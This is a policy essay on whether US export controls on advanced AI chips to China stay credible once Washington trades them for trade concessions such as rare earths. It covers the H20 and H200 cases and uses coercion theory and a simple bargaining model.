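# Do security export controls stay credible once they are traded for economic concessions?

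## Which security export controls has Washington bargained over?

Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them, arguing that both would strengthen the Chinese military. Since April 2025 it has also imposed, suspended and relaxed controls during trade talks with Beijing. The talks also covered tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons.

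Critics argue that once Washington has traded a security control for a shipment of magnets, other governments will doubt the next control it announces. Defenders see the controls as leverage that a negotiator would be foolish not to use. Both arguments depend on what Washington has traded. Officials openly exchanged some controls for Chinese concessions, but in other cases, including that of the most powerful chip so far, observers infer an exchange that officials did not spell out.

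### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides on licence applications. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), ECRA and its predecessors limit controls to genuine national-security concerns and specific foreign-policy aims such as human rights.

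The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several instruments, some easier to withdraw than others. A published rule amends the export regulations for every exporter at once, and it can take effect quickly. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chips in overseas data centres, took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Formally, removing a rule takes another rule, but officials can stop applying the old one before then. The same November document also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's scheme for limiting chip exports country by country. BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025 and had never enforced the scheme, but it stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

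BIS can impose a control without publishing a rule by sending a specific company an "is informed" letter, which says that certain sales now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. CSIS describes such letters as typically narrow stopgaps. They are also the easiest control to drop, because BIS can undo one with a second letter, without changing any published text.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. By CSIS's count, BIS added an average of ten Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. BIS's regulations have long let an interagency committee add a name by majority vote but require a unanimous vote to remove one. Still, it has proved easy to bargain over how far the list's restrictions extend. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended them to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Weeks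 later it suspended the rule, which took no company off the list. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

Licensing policy, the standard by which BIS judges applications, is the least visible instrument. BIS may apply a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them, or it may review them case by case. Switching from the first to the second can let large quantities through even though exporters still need a licence. Slow reviews can also block trade that the written policy allows. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average review times of over 180 days, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days.

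### The 2022 controls and the refusal to trade them

In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and it widened both sets of controls in 2023 and 2024. It argued mainly that China used these items to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate. It also cited human rights abuses. The equipment controls guard against China getting around the chip controls by making equivalent chips at home. BIS also relied on the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It used the rule to claim authority over lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

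These measures reached much further into ordinary commerce than older controls on missiles or nuclear materials. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, in the online law and policy journal Just Security, traces this partly to China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which aims to break down the barriers between civilian and defence industries. To constrain the Chinese military, Washington would have to constrain civilian technology as well. The American rationale also widened over time to include winning an AI race. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back its technological rise, and some allies wondered whether commercial rivalry lay behind them. The security rationale was therefore already becoming less clear before anyone in Washington offered to trade a chip control.

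Officials kept security export controls out of trade negotiations. According to Just Security, they held that national-security measures were not concessions to be traded for commercial gains. CSIS goes further, saying that controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" and that Washington adjusted them only when an adversary changed its behaviour, new technology reduced a risk or a new threat appeared.

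In 2018 Washington bargained over an export ban on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE that April, after finding that it had made false statements about disciplining the staff behind illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American components and soon halted its main operations. President Donald Trump, who was working on a larger trade deal with China at the time, lifted the ban at the personal request of President Xi Jinping, according to TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. "Too many jobs in China lost," Trump wrote on Twitter in May. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and accepted outside compliance monitors in a settlement in June.

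The case is a limited precedent because the ban punished one company for breaking the law and did not rest on a judgement that the components were too dangerous to sell. But Beijing could learn from it that a request from one leader to the other might undo a decision that BIS had presented as law enforcement.

### Bargaining since April 2025

The larger change came with the trade war of 2025. Trump announced steep tariffs on 2 April, and China retaliated by requiring export licences for several rare earths, which threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Talks in Geneva in May eased the tariffs and were meant to ease the mineral controls. Around the same time, the Commerce Department warned companies that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world violated US controls. Beijing objected that this undermined the Geneva agreement, and CSIS reports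 that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Washington answered with new controls on chip-design software, ethane, jet-engine technology and other goods. At talks in London in June, it agreed to lift them if China allowed rare-earth exports.

US officials were open about the purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC on 11 June that if China wanted to annoy the United States, the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". The two governments were now discussing export controls and trade together, which TTNews noted Beijing had long wanted.

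A broader truce followed when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. According to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026), Trump lowered tariffs, and China agreed to crack down on fentanyl precursors, resume soybean purchases and pause rare-earth controls. Each side also suspended some of its export-control measures. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September that it would run to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

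The table lists the main episodes, with what officials or observers have said about an exchange.

| Date | What happened | Link to a Chinese concession |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then said it would license them. | US officials stated it. China denied it, as Just Security records. |
| May–June 2025 | BIS restricted chip-design software by letter, then agreed in London to lift the restriction. | US officials stated it: TTNews quotes Lutnick on rare-earth magnets. |
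| September–November 2025 | BIS issued the Affiliates Rule and suspended it after the Busan meeting. | Both governments stated it. China suspended its own new rules in the same truce, as CSIS describes. |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and BIS eased its licensing policy. | Observers infer it. The announcement named no Chinese concession. |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed on new trade bodies. | No exchange over chips reported. |
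| September 2026 | The two met in Washington and extended the truce; BIS later extended the Affiliates Rule suspension to the same date. | The matching dates imply it. |
| 16–19 November 2026 | BIS published new limits on chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. | None claimed. BIS gave a security reason; China objected that the rule broke the leaders' understandings. |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. | No exchange over chips reported. |
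| To 10 January 2027 | Tariff relief, the Affiliates Rule suspension and China's pauses on mineral controls continue. | Both governments stated it, as terms of the truce. |

### The H20

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, built the H20 to meet US export limits for China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 a TPP of roughly 2,400, against about 15,800 for the H200. But the H20 kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

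In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China now needed a licence, and the sales stopped. Three months later it assured the company that shipments could resume. The licence requirement stayed in place, but Washington was now willing to grant licences.

Accounts differ on whether the reversal was one of the concessions Washington made for rare earths. TTNews reported in June that the effective ban on high-end chips had not been up for negotiation in London, while CSIS lists licensed H20 exports among the American commitments in the June deal. Both may be right, because the H20 was by design not a high-end chip. In July, Lutnick supported the CSIS version, telling CNBC that the administration had put the H20 into the deal over magnets. According to Just Security, Chinese officials then contradicted him, saying that Washington had decided on its own and that China had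 not asked for the change.

Each government had a motive for its version. Washington could more easily defend a sale that secured magnets than one Nvidia had lobbied for, and Beijing would owe nothing in return if it had not requested the chip. The timing and Lutnick's words make an exchange the more likely explanation, though it was unclear at the time what the two sides had agreed in London. In August the administration gained a further motive for allowing the sales when it made the licences conditional on a 15% share of the revenue.

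The H20 also differed in kind from the other goods in the June bargain. The controls on software and ethane were only a few weeks old when Washington offered to lift them, and ethane, a raw material for plastics, has no obvious military importance. The H20 restriction was part of a series of AI-chip controls that began in 2022. The comfort that China hawks had drawn from the London talks lasted about five weeks.

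### The H200

The H200 is a much stronger chip, which developers use to train and run advanced AI models. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one generation older than the Blackwell chips that Washington still withholds from China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell the H200 in China under a presumption of denial.

In December 2025, some weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump said on social media that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS released a rule to implement this on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. The change covers commercially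 available chips that perform at or below the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS is still likely to refuse applications linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programmes.

To qualify for the new policy, an exporter must document the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory capacity and bandwidth, chip-to-chip connection speed, and peak power. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the figures before export. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States for this testing on their way to China, which incurs a 25% tariff.

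The exporter must also certify that American customers face no shortage or delay, and that production for China takes no factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must stay below half of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If American customers had received a million units of a chip, exporters could send just under 500,000 to China.

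The strictest paperwork concerns who will use the chips. Exporters must describe the physical security of the receiving site and submit the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote use. They must also identify the buyer's remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other jurisdictions. If the buyer sells AI as an online service, the exporter must verify further commitments, including that nobody will transfer model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) without disclosure.

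These terms serve two purposes. Checks on users and remote access address the military risk that justified the original control. The supply conditions mainly protect American buyers, although they may also serve security indirectly by preserving an American lead in compute, the processing power available for AI. Neither set of conditions makes the chip weaker. BIS regarded it in 2025 as too dangerous to sell in almost any circumstances, but by 2026 considered it fit for sale to some customers.

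It is uncertain whether Beijing gave anything in return. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a special licensing agreement that the two governments had negotiated, and says Trump made his decision after his summit with Xi. It also cites months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump's announcement mentioned security conditions and a payment to the United States.

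China's behaviour afterwards also doesn't fit well with the idea of a simple trade. In January 2026, Mayer Brown noted that Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing H200 chips, and that officials had told domestic companies not to buy them unless necessary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that Beijing required each company to keep most of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland.

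Washington, meanwhile, had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If they are right, BIS relaxed the control further in practice than the January text suggests.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why shipments had stopped. AsiaOne relayed a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The quarter's sales cannot account for that stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread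 over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Beijing was by then limiting the trade more tightly than Washington was, so if the H200 was a concession, China did not take much of it.

### The 2026 summits and the November rule

Washington has also bargained by holding back new controls. According to Just Security, press reports before talks in Stockholm in the summer of 2025 suggested that the administration had frozen new export controls to avoid upsetting the negotiations. CSIS finds an implicit promise to do this in the June deal, and writes that after Busan Washington effectively paused every export-control action that might seem to affect China. Such restraint is hard to measure because it is undocumented, but it may have been worth more to Beijing than any single licence.

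Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi visited Washington in September, but neither side has announced much on chips from these meetings. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists their results: new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) adds American coal sales and a working group on agriculture. Neither lists a change to chip controls.

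The pause in new controls ended on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule on overseas data centres, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. BIS justified the rule only on security grounds, as a way to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology against the United States. The release may have been timed to add pressure before a negotiation, but domestic politics could explain the timing at least as well. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and calls in Washington for tighter measures against China were growing.

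Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said agriculture was easier to advance than AI and semiconductor controls, and that both sides might want quick results.

China's Commerce Ministry said that the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November, however, it extended its pause on restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. The pause was due to end on 27 November and now lasts until 10 January. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided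 what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could still escalate if the next American measure went further. Neither said that China had extended the pause in exchange for anything.

Congress took the initiative in early December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 4 December). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That bill is not yet law, and BIS continues to review H200 applications case by case. Trump and Xi expect to meet again later in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida, a few weeks before the truce expires.

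## What makes an export control credible?

Critics who say that bargaining has damaged the credibility of American export controls may have any of three beliefs in mind. The first is persistence, the belief that Washington will keep a control in place if it gets nothing for lifting it. The second is assurance, the target's belief that Washington will lift a restriction and keep it lifted if the target complies. The third is sincerity, the belief that the security reason Washington gives for a control is the real one. A control can have some of these without the others. If Washington kept a chip control for decades for the reason it announced, but Beijing was certain that no concession would bring relief, the control would have persistence and sincerity but no assurance.

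Which belief matters depends on the audience. If Washington only wants to keep chips out of China, Beijing has to believe in persistence, or it will keep pushing for removal. If Washington wants a concession, Beijing needs assurance as well. Sincerity matters less to Beijing, which has long seen the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Courts and Congress care a great deal about sincerity because the Export Control Reform Act ties controls to security and foreign policy. Allies need both persistence and sincerity before they give up their own sales. CSIS reports that they worry about being "left holding the bag" if Washington reverses course.

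Companies invest years ahead, so they mostly need controls to persist. According to Just Security, foreign buyers of American technology may also fear that Washington will one day impose new controls on what they have bought, just to gain leverage in a trade negotiation.

To get the most from an export control in trade talks, Washington has to convince Beijing that it would lift the control in exchange for soybean purchases or magnet supplies. But allies and courts can hear this too, which gives them reason to doubt that the control was about security.

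### The assurance problem

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes or blocks something regardless of what the opponent wants, while coercion hurts the opponent, or threatens to, until he changes his behaviour. Jail can serve either purpose. It succeeds at confining criminals when many of them are behind bars, but at scaring people away from crime when few are.

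Export controls can be used for denial or for leverage. A control used for denial succeeds for as long as it keeps chips out of China. A control used for leverage succeeds when Beijing makes a concession to have it lifted, and Washington then has to lift it. Schelling wrote that coercive pain must be "avoidable by accommodation", because a victim who will suffer either way has no reason to comply.

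Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains why a promise to spare an opponent who complies is harder to make believable with some threats than with others. A deterrent threat is meant to keep an opponent from starting something. Nothing happens to him as long as he complies, and each day without punishment confirms the promise. A threat meant to make him act, which Schelling called "compellence", usually requires the coercer to start the punishment and promise to stop. The coercer also has to promise not to demand more. Someone who retreats a mile on demand wants to know that he won't be told to retreat another, and Schelling thought that little except a long record of kept promises could show this in advance. Chip controls used as leverage are a form of compellence because China is already subject to them.

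Withholding supplies can work well to compel another government when the condition for restoring them is clear. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and refused to leave. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they complied. Truman had attached one penalty to one demand, and the French could tell when they had met the demand.

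In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly (2025) argues that scholars and officials have focused too much on threats and too little on this promise of relief. He cites counts in which American threats, despite the country's power, succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method. He attributes many failures to an "assurance dilemma": steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of relief less so. Pauly developed the argument earlier in an article on the Iranian nuclear talks, summarised in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024).

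Pauly's closest parallel to the chip controls is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which he discusses in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States. When the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions, and in November he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision. But the embargo was severe and entirely believable, and Japan still did not comply.

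Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it complies, and most of them apply to the chip talks. Coercers often attach several demands to one penalty, so meeting one demand brings no relief. The London deal was fairly simple, but the Busan truce put everything from fentanyl to the Affiliates Rule into one package. If China falls short on soybean purchases, it can't be sure which American measure will return.

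A target may also doubt that the official it is negotiating with controls the penalty. In 2017, Congress restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia. In the chip talks, Just Security could not establish whether the American negotiators in Geneva knew when the Commerce Department would issue its warning about Huawei chips. Eighteen months later the confusion was public, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whose promise to rely on. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, although the Commerce Department announced it. On the day of its release, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision.

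The target may also fear that a concession will reveal something that invites further demands. Pauly's examples are secret weapons programmes. In a trade negotiation, a concession could reveal how much the control hurts. If Beijing offers a lot for access to a chip, Washington may ask for more.

American power does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a target considers both how likely the coercer is to punish it if it resists and how likely the coercer is to show restraint if it complies. A stronger coercer can punish more easily, but it can also return more easily with new demands. In March 2018 they presented 1,028 Americans with a hypothetical crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had military superiority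 in the region, and others that the United States did. The researchers also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

When China was more powerful, respondents found its threat more believable and its assurance less believable. They found the assurance more believable when China had kept the earlier deal, and they were more willing to give way when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The experiment measured how ordinary Americans react to a military threat, so it is only indirect evidence about Chinese officials and trade. Still, it suggests that a strong state needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does.

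Assurance doesn't have to be perfect. Pauly stresses that conceding is always a risk, and that targets accept more risk when the punishment is severe.

### A bargaining model

An example with invented numbers shows how persistence and assurance combine. Suppose that removing a chip control is worth 100 to Beijing, and that retaliating, for instance by cutting off rare earths, does it 20 worth of harm through lost sales and damaged relations. If the control would otherwise stay, retaliation is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above 20%, so Beijing can expect it to fail three times out of four and still find it worth trying. If Washington might drop the control anyway, retaliation has to raise the chance of removal by more than 20 percentage points.

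Now suppose that Beijing considers paying for relief instead. It will subtract the chance of getting relief for nothing, so the most it will pay is:

100 × (chance of relief if it concedes − chance of relief anyway)

| Beijing's view of the control | Chance of relief if it concedes | Chance of relief anyway | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington will never lift it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Washington will probably lift it, but only for a concession | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 |
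| Washington is unreliable both ways | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Washington will probably drop it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A control that Washington can never lift may be excellent at denial, but it gives Washington no leverage. If Washington will probably drop a control anyway, it provides neither denial nor leverage. Between the two middle rows, Beijing's top price falls by 50, with 30 due to weaker assurance and 20 to a higher chance that Washington will lift the control without a concession. A government that often reverses itself can therefore lose leverage both by breaking promises to lift controls and by lifting them without getting anything in return.

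A chance of 0.8 is also harder to achieve than it looks, because relief has to last. If Beijing sees a 0.9 chance that Washington will lift the control and a 0.9 chance that Washington will not then reimpose it, the chance of lasting relief is about 0.8.

The option to retaliate also reduces how much Beijing will concede. In the row with 0.8 and 0.1, if retaliation would work half the time, it would be worth 50 minus its cost of 20, or 30, to Beijing. That is better than the 10 Beijing can expect from waiting. Conceding brings an expected 80 before subtracting the value of the concessions, so Beijing will now offer concessions worth at most 50 instead of 70.

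Suppose denying China the chip is worth 60 to the United States. If a deal cuts the control's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.2, Washington loses an expected 42. Leaving retaliation aside, and assuming that a payment is worth as much to Washington as it costs Beijing, any price between 42 and 70 benefits both. But if denial is worth 120, Washington should not sell, because it would lose 84, which is more than Beijing will pay.

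The value of 100 is a guess, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that Washington can get it wrong. If access to a chip is worth only 30 to Beijing, even the best row in the table gives a price of 21.

### Foundational and transactional controls

The controls that Washington should not trade away correspond to what analysts call foundational controls. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note on the H20 decision by the research firm Rhodium Group, distinguished these from transactional controls. It described the controls on chipmaking equipment as foundational, because they aim to hold back China's own chip production, and the brief controls on chip-design software as transactional, because Washington imposed them to bargain. Just Security used the same two terms that October. It defined foundational controls as central to long-term security and not negotiable, and transactional controls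 as ones imposed for leverage that Washington could trade away. It urged the administration to make clear which controls belonged to each category.

The definition depends on a control's purpose, which outsiders have to infer from the type of product, how Washington imposed the control and what officials say about it. For ethane, all three suggested bargaining, but for the H20, whose sale Washington stopped and then allowed within about three months, they suggest different purposes.

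The way Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that the restriction was a bargaining tool. Rhodium Group notes that BIS sent Nvidia its "is informed" letter on 9 April 2025, the day American tariffs on China rose to 125% and shortly after China had restricted seven rare earths. By July, BIS had still not published a rule to follow the letter. But the choice of product suggests a security purpose, since some analysts had argued after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that the controls should extend to chips like the H20 to stop China from deploying its models at scale.

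Officials' statements don't settle whether the H20 ban was a bargaining chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate just after the London talks in June that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July officials claimed for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. They also said they were lifting it to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny the market to Huawei. By that second account, Washington had changed its mind about what served its security, and the ban was neither a lasting control nor a bargaining chip.

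Officials have reasons to misdescribe a control's purpose. Before a negotiation, calling a bargaining chip essential to security lets them demand more in return for it. After a retreat, saying they always meant to trade the control makes the retreat look planned. Beijing and the allies know this, so they won't accept Washington's description without other evidence. The H20 control most likely had a real security purpose and became transactional when Washington found a use for it in the talks. If that is right, a control's category can change after Washington imposes it.

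### Does trading one control discredit the others?

Schelling gives a reason to expect that trading away one control makes others less credible. He wrote that undoing a commitment leads to the "discrediting of other commitments" that a country would still like others to believe. Rhodium Group applied similar reasoning to the H20 chip. It wrote that once Washington had crossed the line against trading technology controls, Beijing might as well press for further concessions.

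But how much an observer should learn from a trade depends on what was traded. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington would trade away any control, including those on chipmaking equipment. Washington then trades away the ethane control. A government willing to trade any control would certainly do this, but one that protects its foundational controls might also do it with, say, 90% probability. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, Beijing's estimate should rise only from 10% to 11%.

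Trading the H20 control gives Beijing more information. Suppose a government willing to sell anything would trade it with a probability of 0.9, and a more careful government with a probability of only 0.3. If Beijing again starts with a 10% suspicion that it faces the first kind of government, the trade raises that suspicion to 25%. The damage comes mainly from trading controls that observers had considered foundational, so trading other controls need not discredit the foundational ones as long as outsiders can tell the two apart beforehand.

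A control is harder to keep credible when it sets a limit on a continuous scale. Schelling described how a child told not to go in the water first puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and never takes a step large enough to provoke a response. Chip performance has no natural stopping point, so an official who has approved the H20 and then the H200 will find it harder to explain why the next chip is different in principle. The step from selling chips to selling the machines that make them is easier to see, and the main exchanges since April 2025 have not relaxed the controls on that equipment.

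Recent American behaviour also counts against a general collapse in credibility. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed broad new limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* took the proposal as a sign that competition with China sets "hard limits" on Trump's deal-making. These limits were not export controls, but the rule on overseas data centres followed in November.

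New restrictions may restore one kind of credibility while weakening another. After the November rule, Beijing had reason to think that Washington would grant less relief without a concession. But Beijing also charged that the rule broke the leaders' understandings, which was a complaint about assurance. In the model, suppose the chance of relief without a concession falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of relief after a concession falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The gap between the two is still 0.2, so the largest concession Beijing would make stays at 20, and Washington has strengthened denial without gaining leverage.

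Beijing's beliefs are not public, and its statements are part of the bargaining. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a "muddled path" between deal-making and strict enforcement as the most likely course for American policy, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House advisers keep Washington from committing to either. That would leave Beijing close to the row with 0.5 and 0.3, unsure whether controls will last or whether concessions will remove them.

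### Selling a control and relaxing one

Governments can relax some controls without losing credibility. They have always removed controls on goods that no longer pose much risk, and a control that never changed with the technology would raise doubts about whether its purpose was really security. Just Security suggests reviewing the control list for items that are now widely available, even inside China, such as older civil nuclear goods and certain machine tools. Washington could announce the removal of such items during trade talks and take credit for it without giving up anything important to security.

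A government could also relax a control in return for a security concession. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Pauly argues that the deal was possible partly because the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. Such relief supports sincerity, because the coercer gives up pressure only when the danger that justified it has shrunk. But it does not guarantee assurance, as the United States showed when it later withdrew from the agreement.

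Trading a control for money or market access removes the restriction without reducing the risk. Tech Policy Press quotes Trump's explanation of the H200 decision: "the United States is getting 25% of the chips", by which he meant the revenue. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) argue in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* that a government that drops such protections to accommodate business must explain whose interests it is serving.

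Some cases fall between these types. Trading a chip licence for rare earths helps American weapons makers, but this security benefit is unrelated to the danger of selling the chip. Under the sliding scale, Washington would allow sales of better chips as China's own improve. This has a genuine security rationale, because withholding a product achieves less when the buyer can get an equivalent at home. But Rhodium Group points out that it would also reward China for advancing its own chips, since each advance would oblige Washington to relax its controls further.

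One way to tell whether Washington relaxed a control on security grounds or traded it away is to ask whether it would reimpose the control because new evidence showed a greater military risk or because soybean purchases stopped. The Affiliates Rule was fairly clearly traded away, because its suspension ends with the trade truce, whether or not the subsidiaries the rule covers have become more dangerous. The H200 policy is harder to classify. It is not among the terms that lapse with the truce, and it includes real checks on military users, but the president described it as a source of income.

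## What can flexible controls win in a negotiation?

In July 2025 Bloomberg TV asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether Washington had swapped chips for rare earths. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that he called the deal "all part of a mosaic". "They had things we wanted," he said. "We have things they wanted." Most defences of flexible controls start from the same idea. If Beijing wants something that Washington is withholding, Washington can ask for a concession in return, but not if it has ruled out every sale in advance.

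### The case for leverage

In the spring of 2025 Washington needed a quick response to China's curbs on rare-earth magnets. China processes around 90% of the materials for these magnets, according to Asianet Newsable. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that all American missile guidance systems contain them, and that duplicating even part of China's supply will take many years and probably hundreds of billions of dollars. New mines could not open in time to help car factories that were about to run out of magnets. Washington could live with the shortage, offer lower tariffs, or restrict something that China needed just as urgently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick compared the American curbs of that May to a card that Washington had to play after China restricted magnets.

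The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an older version of this argument in January 2023, three months after the Biden administration's first chip controls. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) called those controls a mistake. It argued that the power to deny China advanced chips was growing more valuable, and that Washington was giving that power up by using it all at once. It recommended keeping China dependent on American technology and cutting off access only when necessary.

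In Schelling's terms, CNAS was recommending deterrence. That needs an easier promise than compellence, which Washington has had to rely on since it cut China off, so the argument was stronger before October 2022 than it is now. Rhodium Group concedes that keeping China dependent was arguably viable then, but thinks the controls have since hardened Beijing's drive for self-reliance. CNAS also had a security aim, leverage over China's development of AI, so its argument does not automatically extend to trading chip access for soybean purchases.

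Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, favours a sliding scale because fixed limits soon go out of date. The October 2022 rules treated chip production at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, when the leading manufacturers had already reached newer processes at 7 and 5. If the limits moved with the technology, Washington could protect the most advanced processes while American companies kept their Chinese customers and their knowledge of the Chinese industry. Triolo notes that American firms know much less about China's chip plants since the controls forced them to withdraw their staff. Lutnick put the idea more crudely on CNBC, saying Washington would sell China only its "fourth best" chip and stay one step ahead of what Chinese companies could build (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

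All of this assumes that chips will stay valuable to Beijing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions this, because smugglers get around the controls and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to build competitive models with less computing power. If that is right, the leverage that CNAS saw growing in 2023 is shrinking. A negotiator could take this as a reason to trade the controls away soon. Chatham House would rather rely less on hardware controls and add controls on large training runs, cloud access and the use of finished models.

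### From the tariffs to the London deal

The exchange of April to June 2025 is the best test of the case for leverage, because Washington imposed controls, traded them and got something back within three months. Accounts differ on the order of events. Rhodium Group places the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips after the London talks and the curbs on design software before the Geneva talks. Government documents and company filings put both after Geneva and before London. The order matters because each government accused the other of breaking the Geneva deal first.

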